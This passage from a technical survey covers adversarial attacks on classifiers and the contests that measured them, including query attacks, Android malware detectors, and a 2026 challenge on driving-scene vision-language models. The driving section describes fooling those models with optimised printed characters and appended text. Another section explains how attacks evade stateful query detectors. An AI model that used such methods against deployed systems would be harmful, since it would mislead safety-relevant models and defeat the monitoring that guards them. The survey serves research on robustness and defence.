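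A non-targeted attacker can start from noise because any wrong label will do. If a model spread noise images evenly over 1,000 classes, 99.9% of them would be valid starting points for a non-targeted attack, but only 0.1% for a targeted attack, which needs one chosen label. Targeted attackers therefore start from a real image that already has the chosen label. *GuidedRay* (2026), a targeted attack, still assumes that the attacker has at least one such image. A non-targeted attacker can also start closer to the clean image by blending noise into it only until the label changes.

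### Estimating a gradient from yes-or-no answers

The Boundary Attack discards every move that brings back the true label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, make use of those failures too. Their attack repeats three steps:

1. Take a misclassified image and search the line between it and the clean image, halving the interval each time, to find a misclassified point very close to the boundary.
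2. Submit a batch of images, each a tiny step from that point in a random direction. Multiply each direction by +1 if the model gets the image wrong and by −1 if it gets it right, and average the results.
3. Move in the averaged direction, starting with a long step and halving it until the model gets the image wrong.

The average estimates the direction that leads most directly into the misclassified region. Suppose an image has two colour values and the true direction is (0.8, 0.6). The attacker tries one step up and one step down in each value, using four queries. The classifier mislabels the image after the steps (1, 0) and (0, 1) and labels it correctly after (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Reversing the two failed steps and averaging all four gives (0.5, 0.5), which is about 8 degrees off the true direction. The failed steps provide half of the information in this estimate. For a real photograph,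 the attack uses 100 directions in the first round and more in later rounds.

Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. The table gives the median L2 distance from the clean image.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, non-targeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, non-targeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
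| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

A distance of 9.75 is about 6 colour steps per value, and 0.84 is about half a step. Images from HopSkipJump's targeted version were still further from the clean image after 20,000 queries than those from its non-targeted version after 1,000. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the harder goal and partly to the starting point, because a search that begins at an arbitrary photograph of the target class may get stuck. In 1,000 queries, a version for L∞ distance brought half of the non-targeted images within 16/255, the highest limit of the 2017 contest.

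The attack also helps to distinguish masked gradients from real robustness. On handwritten digits, with an L∞ limit of 0.3 and 50,000 queries, it fooled a distilled network on 99% of images but an adversarially trained one on only 11.0%. I-FGSM, with full access to the adversarially trained network, fooled it on 7.4%.

### Random search on class scores

An attacker who sees the scores learns from every query whether a change helped. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses little besides this feedback. Its L∞ attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly moving each colour in each stripe up or down by the full ε. It then picks a square at a random position, chooses a new direction for each colour within it, and submits the result. The attack keeps the change if it narrows the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other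 class. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the squares start 50 pixels wide and shrink on a fixed schedule.

These are the non-targeted results on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) and at most 10,000 queries. The query counts cover successful attacks only.

| Network | Failures | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
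| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

A median of 1 query means that the random stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the images. HopSkipJump, which used only the model's labels, had a median L∞ distance of 0.057 on a ResNet-50 after 1,000 queries, so it had fooled the model on fewer than half of its images within 0.05. The tests used different photographs, but that cannot explain such a large difference.

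The square shape reduces the number of queries needed because the early layers of these networks process small square patches, and a solid square completely fills more of them than any other shape of the same area. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the changed pixels instead, the average on ResNet-50 rose from 73 queries to 339.

Query attacks can outperform attacks with full access to the model. In one test, researchers used L2 changes of up to 2.0 to attack a digit classifier that had been adversarially trained against L∞ changes. PGD with 100 random starts left its accuracy at 59.8%, while Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%. PGD relies on the classifier's gradients, which were misleading here, and Square Attack does not use them. AutoAttack includes Square Attack as its query attack.

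### The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge brought label-only attacks into a public contest. The organisers, Brendel and colleagues, report 352 participants in the defence track, 96 in the non-targeted track and 63 in the targeted track, with more than 3,000 submissions in all. The models classified 64-by-64-pixel images into the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The organisers collected new photographs for testing.

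A non-targeted attack received a photograph and access to one defence. For each photograph, it could submit up to 1,000 images to the defence and received only the label for each. It had to return a misclassified image as close as possible to the original in L2 distance. Unlike in 2017, there was no perturbation limit, and each attack could make a different image for each defence.

Defences had to be deterministic and stateless. A deterministic defence gives the same image the same label every time. Without the first rule, an image might fool a defence on one query and not on the next, and an attack could not use binary search to find the decision boundary. A stateless defence judges each image without regard to earlier ones. Brendel and colleagues introduced this rule so that a defence could not memorise the clean photograph and recognise altered copies.

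Queries made the contest slow to run. Testing 100 attacks against 100 models on 200 images would have required two billion queries, which would have taken up to 925 days on one graphics processor. The elimination rounds reduced the time to at most 82 days.

### Turning distances into a score

Let d(a, s, m) be the L2 distance between photograph s and the image that attack a found for it against model m. The scores were

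attack score of a = median of d(a, s, m) over all photographs s and the five best models m,

model score of m = median over all photographs s of the smallest d(a, s, m) among the five best attacks a.

Attackers wanted a low score and defenders a high one. If an attack failed, the organisers recorded the distance from the photograph to a uniform grey image, according to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)*, the track's page on the contest website. For a photograph whose 12,288 colour values typically differ from mid-grey by 0.25, that distance is about 28. An invented example with one model and five photographs shows how the scores work:

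| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photo 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 28 (failed) | 28 (failed) | 1.2 |
| Attack B | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Attack A wins with a median score of 1.2, although it fails on two photographs and B never fails. How bad the worst results are doesn't affect the median until they make up half of the total. One more failure would raise A's score to 28.

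In a contest with a fixed limit on the size of the change, the ranking of these attacks would depend on the limit. At an L2 limit of 1.5, A succeeds on 60% of the photographs and B on none. At 2.5, A still succeeds on 60%, but B succeeds on all of them. Counting errors measures how often an attack succeeds within a given limit, whereas the challenge's median measures how large a change the attack needs to succeed on half the photographs. With the median, the organisers did not have to pick a limit in advance, but it still describes only one point on the curve of success rate against size of change.

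The challenge scored defences image by image, so the model's score in the example is the median of the last row, also 1.2. A photograph that the model mislabels without any attack counts as a distance of zero, according to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*. Such errors therefore lower a defence's score sharply. If a model mislabels 40% of clean photographs, its score is the distance at which the attacks have succeeded on only a sixth of the rest. If it mislabels more than half, its score is zero.

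### What the winners did

AIcrowd's leaderboard for the non-targeted track lists the five best scores, without names, as 1.600, 1.639, 2.124, 2.224 and 2.293. If pixel values are on a 0-to-1 scale, a score of 1.600 is a change of nearly 4 colour steps per value.

JeromeR, a team from Montreal, won the track by combining transfer with queries. It computed two attacks on each of 11 surrogates, six of them adversarially trained, but kept only the direction of each change. It then queried the target to find how far it had to go in each direction before the label changed. It took the smallest change that worked and improved it with the Boundary Attack. The team found that directions from adversarially trained surrogates reached the target's decision boundary with much smaller changes than directions from the other surrogates.

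The second-placed entry, by Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong, was mainly a random walk like the Boundary Attack, starting from an image transferred from one of the organisers' example models. It drew its random changes on a 10 by 10 grid and stretched them over the middle of the image, which left 300 numbers to search instead of 12,288. It also learned which directions had worked. Petuum-CMU, in third place, computed three attacks on a single robust surrogate and returned the closest image that fooled the target, which takes only a few queries. If the leaderboard follows the official ranking, the top two entries, which went on to search along the boundary, scored about 1.6, and Petuum-CMU, which did not, scored 2.1.

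One participant's account, *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018), gives transfer a larger role, describing most winning attacks as versions of PGD computed on large, adversarially trained ensembles. Of the top three non-targeted entries, only the winner fits this description reasonably well, though all three used a surrogate in some part of the attack.

Petuum-CMU also won the defence track, with three networks trained by a method called TRADES. The TRADES training loss is the usual loss on clean images plus a penalty for how much the output changes when an attack alters the image. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), the paper that introduced TRADES, reports that the winning entry beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean L2 distance.

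### Making better random guesses

Brunner and Diehl came second in the targeted track, behind Petuum-CMU, with a modified Boundary Attack. The original attack tries all sideways directions equally often. Brunner and colleagues argue that some directions are much more promising, and their entry favoured these in two ways.

The entry replaced independent noise in each pixel with Perlin noise, a computer-graphics technique that produces smooth, cloud-like patterns. Like toshi-k's smoothed gradients in 2017, these patterns were meant to survive filtering. The entry also mixed each random move equally with the gradient of a surrogate, after removing the part of the gradient that pointed directly towards or away from the clean image. The surrogate consisted of two models that the organisers had given to everyone. A poor surrogate slows this attack down, but may make a pure transfer attack fail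 altogether.

The plain Boundary Attack reached a median distance of 20.2 in targeted attacks on the challenge's five best models. Smooth noise reduced this to 15.1, and adding the surrogate reduced it to 9.5.

A simpler experiment in the non-targeted track added random patterns to the photograph at a set distance and shortened the distance whenever a pattern fooled the model. The median distance was 11.15 with independent noise. With Perlin noise it was 4.28, which was good enough for a place in the top ten. The team did not try this for targeted attacks because a random pattern is much less likely to produce one chosen label than any of 199 wrong ones.

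In a later test on ImageNet, the team added a mask that concentrates changes where the current image still differs most from the clean one. After 15,000 queries, the plain Boundary Attack had come within the required distance on 33% of targeted attempts, and the version with all three improvements on 85%. A transfer attack using PGD succeeded on 9%.

### What 1,000 queries can miss

The distance an attack finds is only an upper limit on the smallest change that fools a model, and the 1,000 labels allowed in the challenge may not be enough to get close to that minimum. In Chen and colleagues' test on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median distance fell by a factor of nearly 12 between 1,000 and 20,000 queries.

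The organisers checked for this by attacking the three winning defences with four gradient-based attacks that had full access to the models. The defences had clearly outperformed the example models in the contest, but Brendel and colleagues report that only a small part of this advantage remained. They also found that the winning attacks, though limited to 1,000 queries, came much closer to the strength of full-access attacks than the example attacks had. Unlike the 2017 contest, this one tested each defence against attacks made for it, but still not against the strongest possible attacks.

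Its rules also excluded defences that answer randomly, so it provides no evidence about them. Chen and colleagues used handwritten digits to test one such defence, a classifier that takes a majority vote over random points near the input. The HopSkipJump attack had trouble locating the boundary until they made its search less precise. It then fooled the classifier on 82% of digits with 2,000 queries, at an L∞ limit of 0.3.

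More recent attacks are designed to extract more information from each label. Many use ray search, which measures the distance along a straight line from the clean image to the point where the label changes, then turns the line to shorten that distance. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) combines this search with surrogates, much as Brunner and Diehl did with the random walk. *GuidedRay* uses no surrogate and relies on its images of the target class. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) introduces an attack that needs fewer queries to estimate which way to move the image.

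### Defences that remember earlier queries

The stateless rule excluded another family of defences, which look for signs of an attack in the sequence of queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses the fact that successive queries in an attack tend to be close together, because the attack moves in small steps and samples many points around the current image to estimate where the boundary lies. *Blacklight* (2020) adds that the final image must closely resemble the original, so an attack cannot avoid sending similar images. Blacklight computes a set of short fingerprints for each image and compares them with those of earlier queries.

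Such systems work well against attacks that aren't designed to evade them. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) found that Blacklight and a similar system called PIHA reduced the success rate of ordinary query attacks to zero. An attack method called OARS uses each rejection as another yes-or-no answer and adjusts its step sizes until the detector stops rejecting its queries. *AdvQDet* (2024) found that attacks using OARS succeeded 37% to 100% of the time against Blacklight and PIHA.

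Newer detectors do better against OARS. *AdvQDet* reports detecting all six adapted attacks after about three queries on average, with none succeeding. *Query Provenance Analysis* examines the whole pattern of queries and reports an attack success rate of 4.08%, compared with about 83% against older systems. Both results come from the detectors' own developers, and Blacklight also looked nearly perfect until someone designed an attack to evade it. No detector of this kind can stop a transfer attack that submits a single image, because there is no sequence of queries to examine.

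False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of a security camera, whose harmless stills are nearly identical and may look like an attack. Another method flags sequences in which the model's two most probable classes are almost tied, a sign that someone is probing the boundary. By then, however, the attacker may be close to success. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of similarity-based detectors can catch at a given rate of false alarms. Before then, developers had mostly chosen the similarity threshold by hand, keeping whatever worked in their tests.

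## Contests with other limits on the attacker and other kinds of data

The 2017 and 2018 contests measured an attack by how far it moved colour values. This measure works poorly for some changes. Rotating a photograph by ten degrees alters most of its colour values, many by a large amount, but people would still give it the same label. Removing one permission from a phone app is a tiny edit, but the app may stop working. Later contests instead used human judges, a count of changes or a penalty in the score.

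| Contest | Data | What the attacker could change | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted Adversarial Examples, 2018 | photographs of birds and bicycles | anything, if all human judges agreed on the label | one confident error broke a defence |
| ImageNet contest, 2021 | photographs in 1,000 classes | anything, but judges marked the result | successful images, weighted by human marks |
| SaTML 2025 | Android apps | up to 100 yes-or-no features | share of malware still detected |
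| ECML-PKDD 2025, attack task | particle jets | measured values, the less the better | errors caused and size of the change |
| ECML-PKDD 2025, robustness task | particle jets | randomly chosen values, redrawn from the data | average of clean and adversarial accuracy |
| CVPR 2026 | driving scenes with questions | camera images, and text after each question | how wrong the answers were, minus penalties |

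### Any image that people agree on

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest with no limit on how much attackers could change an image. A defence would classify each image as a bird or a bicycle, or abstain. Attackers could submit an altered photograph, a rotated one, or an untouched one that the model misclassified. An attacker would break the defence with an image that several human judges all agreed was obviously a bird but the defence classified as a bicycle, or the reverse.

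Attackers would get each defence's code and parameters, and the organisers planned to publish the submitted attacks every week. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money. To stop defences from abstaining on everything, the organisers required correct answers on 80% of a private set of clean photographs.

This is a much harsher test than an average score. The winning defence of 2017 misclassified about one attacked image in twenty, and here a single confident error would have eliminated it. But the rule treats a defence with one obscure error the same as one that fails on every image. It also treats abstaining as harmless, although an attacker who can make a car's vision system abstain at will might still cause an accident. Surviving for 90 days would depend partly on how hard people had tried to break the defence.

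The organisers first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks: the Boundary Attack, another query attack on pixels, and an attack that rotated and shifted the image. The project's page, Google's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists an undefended network's accuracy as ranging from 98.8% on the easiest of five tests to 2.5% on the hardest. In May 2024 the page still described the warm-up as under way and the main contest as yet to come, so the main contest seems not to have started in over five years.

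At least one group trained a model for the task. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* shows images that a version of the Boundary Attack produced against a ResNet-50 trained with TRADES. The altered images of bicycles had obvious features of birds, and vice versa. Human judges might have disagreed about such images, and the images would then not have counted.

### Human marks for meaning and quality

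*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that it is hard to say which of two attacks is stronger without a common limit. One attack might recolour a photograph while another bends it. A 2021 contest dealt with this by having people score the results. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the contest drew about a hundred teams and 3,007 submissions.

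The organisers chose 15,000 ImageNet photographs, 15 from each class, that the target models labelled correctly when clean. An attack that did nothing would therefore score zero, unlike in 2017. They used 5,000 photographs in each of three stages. In the first two, a computer calculated

machine score = 100 · (success rate) · √(1 − FID/200) · √(1 − 2(LPIPS − 0.2)).

FID compares the overall statistics of the altered images with those of the clean ones. LPIPS compares each altered image with its original, using a neural network's internal features. Both are zero for identical images. The organisers capped FID at 200. They counted LPIPS values below 0.2 as 0.2 and values above 0.7 as 0.7. An attack with a success rate of 90%, an FID of 40 and an LPIPS of 0.3 would score 72.

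The ten best teams reached the final, as did ten that experts picked from the teams ranked just below them. They submitted programs, which the organisers ran on the last 5,000 photographs. Five people compared each successful image with its original. If most of them thought the meaning had changed, the image scored zero. Otherwise, it scored its average quality mark divided by five, so a perfect attack would have earned 5,000 points.

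| Team | Success rate, stage 2 | Machine score, stage 2 | Final score from judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 82.8% | 74.9 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 76.0% | 57.3 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 76.6% | 63.3 | 1,861 |
| Advers | 80.0% | 66.3 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 80.0% | 56.4 | 1,805 |

AdvRandom won with 44% of the possible points. Its program tried seven L∞ limits in turn, from 4 to 64 colour steps. At each limit it computed an attack on eight surrogates and tested the result on a second group of eight. It stopped once the second group gave the true label a probability below 1%, so photographs that were easy to attack received only faint changes. Advers allowed 32 steps on every photograph and fooled the target on 95.5% of them in the final, but came fourth. Its successful images averaged about 1.9 marks out of 5, compared with 2.85 for AdvRandom. Both averages count an image as zero if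 its meaning had changed.

GoodAdv probably came second because of a high success rate in the final, although the organisers credit the quality of its images. AdvRandom puts the runner-up's average mark at 2.3, and with that mark GoodAdv would have needed to fool the target on about 92% of the photographs to reach 2,114 points.

Although the contest was called unrestricted, its scoring discouraged visible changes. The judges saw each altered image beside the original and gave the top mark if the two looked basically the same. A rotated or recoloured photograph could therefore lose marks even if anyone would have labelled it correctly. Three of the top five teams used L∞ limits, much as in 2017. The final score also doesn't distinguish failed attacks from successful ones that looked bad.

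Human marking takes a lot of work, and this contest needed up to 25,000 quality marks per team. *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (2025) describes a later contest that scored thirteen teams on both attack success and an automatic measure of image similarity.

### Editing a photograph with an image generator

Recent unrestricted attacks often use diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, published one in August 2026. It works as follows:

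1. Compress the photograph into a smaller grid of numbers and run the diffusion process towards noise for 20 of its 50 steps.
2. Split the noisy grid into coarse structure and fine detail, and add a change to the coarse part only.
3. Remove the noise again and turn the grid back into a photograph.
4. Compute the surrogate's loss on the result, and adjust the change to raise that loss while keeping LPIPS low.
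5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 20 rounds, using momentum.

Finding the gradient in step 4 normally means storing every intermediate stage of the noise removal. IDATA removes noise in steps that can be reversed exactly, so it recalculates each stage when needed instead of storing them all. This reduced peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes.

The table gives average success against ten other networks on 1,000 photographs. DI-FGSM is the attack with random resizing and padding that Xie and colleagues introduced in 2018. The networks misclassified about 10.6% of the clean photographs, and every figure includes these errors.

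| Surrogate | DI-FGSM | Best of eight other attacks | IDATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.5% | 60.9% | 62.7% |
| Inception v3 | 33.0% | 42.1% | 43.0% |
| Swin-B | 45.8% | 64.2% | 65.0% |
| Mixer-B | 30.9% | 55.2% | 56.6% |

IDATA's lead over the best earlier attack is under two percentage points in every row. Its lead over DI-FGSM is much larger and, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, comes mostly from networks whose design differs from the surrogate's. On VGG-19, a convolutional network like ResNet-50, DI-FGSM succeeded on 75.8% of photographs and IDATA on 78.8%. On ViT-B, a transformer, the rates were 18.4% and 53.7%.

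In Pan and colleagues' own test, changing only the coarse structure reduced average success from 67.3% to 65.0%, although they say it improves transfer. It did improve the appearance of the images, lowering LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138. The attack's LPIPS values in the main comparison were all below 0.2, so the 2021 contest's machine score would not have deducted anything for them. However, Pan and colleagues did not use human judges, and the 2021 final showed that people can rank attacks differently from a machine score.

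### Malware and a limit on the number of changes

The 2025 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, tested detectors of malicious Android apps. An altered app has to run and still do its harmful work, but its appearance doesn't matter. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe the contest's rules and their winning entry in *DeepTrust*.

Teams submitted detectors, and the organisers attacked them. In the main track, each app was a list of 1,461,078 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission or contains a certain network address. An L∞ limit would be useless because any change switches a value between 0 and 1. The organisers therefore limited the number of changed features to 25, 50 or 100. The attack could add some kinds of feature but not remove them, much as Biggio and colleagues could only add keywords to PDF files.

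The attack was a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by selection and random variation:

1. Make many lists of changes, starting with features found in harmless apps.
2. Apply each list to the malicious app and ask the detector for its score.
3. Favour the lists with the lowest scores, swap changes between pairs of lists, and replace some changes at random.
4. Repeat until the detector calls the app harmless or the allotted rounds run out.

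The winner was the detector that still caught the most malware after 100 changes. The organisers admitted only detectors that flagged at most 1% of 5,000 harmless apps, because a detector that flagged every app would catch all the malware. They measured detection on 1,250 malicious apps.

| Detector | False alarms | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust (winner) | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
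| SecSVM (baseline) | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| DREBIN (baseline) | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepTrust's first network alone (not entered) | 1.70% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |

After 100 changes, DeepTrust detected nearly four times as much malware as the runner-up, but it missed four-fifths of the malware, up from more than a fifth before the attack. Of the roughly 979 malicious apps it caught at first, it caught about 249 afterwards.

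DeepTrust passes an app through a sequence of networks. The first, which had strong adversarial training, flags the app immediately if its score is high enough. Otherwise a second network, with milder training, may classify it. If neither result is clear enough, the first network's score determines the classification. The last row of the table shows that the first network provides much of the robustness, but alone it raised 85 false alarms, above the limit of 50, while the full sequence raised 49.

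Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that attackers struggle because they cannot tell which network produced a score. This could be a real obstacle, or it could work like gradient masking. An attacker who knew the design could try to fool both networks together. The contest did not test such an attack because the organisers used the same method on every entry.

A changed feature list may not correspond to any working app, so a second track altered the app files themselves. The attack used only changes that a software tool could make without breaking the file. C-PCT did best among the official entries, detecting 35.8% of the malware after up to 100 changes, although it had detected almost none in the first track. DeepTrust, which was not an official entry in this track, detected 77.7%, almost as much as without an attack. This tool could thus do much less to real apps than the attack on feature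 lists suggested, and the order of the detectors also differed between the two tracks.

### Physics data with no picture to check

ECML-PKDD, a European machine learning conference, hosted a 2025 challenge on particle physics. The classifier predicted whether a jet, a narrow spray of particles from a collision, came from top quarks or W bosons. Its input was 87 numbers describing the momentum and direction of the jet's leading particles.

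In the attack task of the ECML-PKDD 2025 competition, teams received a trained network and tried to cause as many errors as possible with the smallest changes to its inputs. *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Adversarial Attack Competition 1st Prize Solution* (Stefanopoulos and Voskou, 2025) describes a winning method similar to PGD attacks on images. The method follows the network's gradients over several rounds, starting from random points and mixing samples together.

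Even a small change to a measurement can be implausible. A 1% shift could fall within the noise of one instrument but well outside that of another. *MiniFool* (2025) introduces an attack that accounts for this by using a statistical test of how probable the changes are, given the experiment's known uncertainties.

The robustness task used the Random Distribution Shuffle Attack, which replaces randomly chosen values in a jet with values drawn from the same columns of the data. It uses a reference network's predictions to find altered jets that fool the network. The effect is like shuffling the weights in a table of people's heights and weights. A chart of all the weights would look the same, but some toddlers would weigh 90 kilograms. Saala, in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in High Energy Physics*, describes what appears to be the same attack and notes that physicists would miss it if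 they compared one variable at a time.

A defence's score was the average of its accuracy on clean jets and on attacked ones. The winners, Stefanopoulos and Voskou (2025), scored 0.80, with 0.88 on clean jets and about 0.72 on attacked ones, and finished 0.02 ahead of second place. *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Model Robustness Competition 1st Prize Solution* describes their method. They imitated the attack to make 15 million training examples, replacing 5 or 10 values in each jet while keeping its original label, and averaged four networks trained on them.

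The 72% is therefore accuracy against a method the winners knew and trained for, on examples computed against someone else's network. An attack computed against their own networks might succeed much more often. The average of 0.80 can also hide a weakness, since accuracies of 0.95 and 0.65 would give the same average. It is also unclear how many of the attacked jets' original labels were still correct, because nobody can check a list of 87 numbers by eye as they would a photograph.

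Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, propose giving implausible examples less weight. Their tool, AURORA, measures how far an attack has moved a record and compares this with a threshold T based on typical values in the clean data. A successful attack counts in full up to T. Its weight then falls steadily, to 0.55 at 1.5T and 0.1 at 2T, and keeps shrinking beyond that. Impossible records, such as a network connection that uses two protocols at once, receive an extra penalty. As the paper describes it, though, this penalty applies only beyond T, so an impossible record close to the original still counts in full.

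### Driving models that answer questions

In 2026 a workshop at CVPR, a computer vision conference, held a contest on models that take in both images and text. Each scene had pictures from six car cameras and questions such as whether an object might cause a collision. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge*, count 54 teams, although the winning team's section gives 85. Attackers could alter the pictures and add text after each question, but not change the question itself.

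Any wrong answer counted, and so did a partly wrong one. A large language model compared each answer with a reference answer and graded its correctness from 0 to 100. The score for one question was

(100 − G) · S · 0.99ᴸ,

where G is the grade, S is the average similarity between the altered and original pictures on a scale from 0 to 1, and L is the number of characters added. If the grade is 20, the similarity is 0.92 and the attacker adds no text, the score is 73.6. Adding five characters would lower it to 70.0 unless they made the answer worse. The organisers averaged these scores over the questions in each scene and then over 200 scenes.

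The first phase used one known model, DriveLM-Agent. The second added a hidden one, Dolphins, and averaged the scores for the two. The table lists the seven highest scores in the second phase, in order, next to each team's score in the first:

| Team | First phase | Second phase | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR-CAS | 52.0 | 76.6 | 1 |
| team_tong | 40.9 | 75.9 | 2 |
| team_Xuzhenyu | 56.4 | 72.3 | struck out |
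| WZBC_AbeLiuXL | 53.9 | 71.2 | 3 |
| JNU_AdvML | 56.1 | 69.3 | 4 |
| team_hymeng | 56.8 | 60.6 | 5 |
| team_jielongzhao | 50.2 | 56.1 | struck out |

The organisers disqualified the entries with the third and seventh highest scores because the teams missed the deadline for a technical report. The rules required every ranked team to describe its method and test each component separately.

MR-CAS blurred the objects that mattered to the questions and printed three lines of meaningless yellow characters, chosen by a genetic algorithm, across every picture. In the team's own tests on a substitute model, random characters lowered the grade more than meaningful words did, and optimised ones lowered it further. Anyone looking at the pictures would see the writing, but their measured similarity was still about 0.92 because the contest compared numerical representations of the pictures.

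WZBC_AbeLiuXL came within 5.4 points of the winner with fainter changes, moving no colour value by more than 10/255. Its attack made the correct answers less probable and pushed the model's internal representation of the pictures away from the original, without aiming for any particular wrong answer. The second-placed team_tong allowed changes of 32/255 and also pulled the model towards particular wrong answers, such as that the scene contained no objects, even though any wrong answer would have scored.

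An entry from team_hymeng, which submitted unaltered pictures and questions, provides a baseline for these scores. It scored 36.71, slightly more than the 20th-placed entry's 36.63. Since it incurred no penalties, the judge must have given the models' ordinary answers an average grade of only about 63. Nearly half of the winner's points were therefore available without an attack, as with clean errors in 2017. The judge's grades vary a little between runs, so the gap of 0.08 is too small to be meaningful, but the 20th-placed attack had no measurable benefit.

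The score did not reflect how dangerous a mistake would be on the road. Every question in a scene had equal weight, so an attacker could earn as much for an incomplete list of objects as for a wrong answer that it was safe to drive on. The models answered questions about still pictures rather than controlling a car, so the contest did not measure whether a wrong answer would have led to a wrong manoeuvre.

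## Controlled comparisons of attacks on the same images

A contest ranks whole programs, each with its own surrogate models, number of rounds and other choices. A benchmark can fix most of these choices and vary only the attack method. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published a benchmark of more than a hundred transfer-based attacks, nearly all newer than the 2017 contest.

### One surrogate and thirteen targets

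The benchmark uses 1,000 photographs derived from the 2017 contest. A non-targeted attack runs for 10 rounds, changing each colour value by 1.6/255 per round and by no more than 16/255 in total. Most tests use a ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, and most methods build on MI-FGSM, the momentum attack that won in 2017.

Each altered photograph goes to 13 models. Eight are ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Four of these are convolutional networks, including the surrogate, and four are transformers, which split a photograph into patches and compare them with one another. The other five models are defences. One is an adversarially trained network. HGD, NRP and DiffPure are designed to remove the attacker's changes before classification, and randomized smoothing combines the labels predicted for many noisy copies of the photograph.

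Wang and colleagues average each attack's success rate over all 13 models. The surrogate is easy to attack, so the table also gives the average without it.

| Attack | What it adds | All 13 models | Without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | many small steps | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| FGSM | one large step | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| MI-FGSM | momentum | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| DI-FGSM | random resizing and padding | 49.6% | 45.6% |
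| VMI-FGSM | variance tuning | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| PGN | flat maxima | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| BSR | block shuffling and rotation | 74.0% | 71.9% |
| L2T | learned transformations | 76.4% | 74.5% |
| MEF | flat maxima | 77.5% | 75.7% |
| OPS | random operators with perturbations | 91.2% | 90.4% |

Attacks have improved a great deal since the 2017 contest. HGD, TSAIL's winning entry in the defence track, misclassifies 17.9% of the photographs under MI-FGSM computed on this single surrogate, and 98.1% under OPS. Attacks computed on a convolutional surrogate still fool transformers less often than they fool other convolutional networks. BSR succeeds on 96.8% of photographs against the convolutional network VGG-16, but on 54.3% against the transformer ViT.

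### Better gradients from the same surrogate

The newer methods in the table mostly keep MI-FGSM's loop and change the gradient that goes into it. Variance tuning looks at the slopes around the current image as well as at the image itself. It computes

V(x) = (average of ∇J(x') over random points x' near x) − ∇J(x),

and then updates the running total with

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + (∇J(xₜ) + V(xₜ)) / ‖∇J(xₜ) + V(xₜ)‖₁.

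In this form the two ∇J terms cancel, so the attack follows the average slope of the neighbourhood. Suppose a colour value has a slope of −0.2 at the current image, but slopes of 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 at four nearby points. I-FGSM would lower the value, but variance tuning raises it because the nearby slopes average 0.4. The negative slope was probably peculiar to the surrogate at that exact point, and another network is unlikely to share it.

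A related idea is to look for flat maxima. Suppose one altered image has a loss of 5 that falls to 1 a short distance away, and another has a loss of 4 that stays above 3.5 throughout its neighbourhood. If the target's loss surface resembles the surrogate's but is slightly shifted, the image with the lower but broader peak is more likely to fool it. An attack called RAP searches for such images by solving

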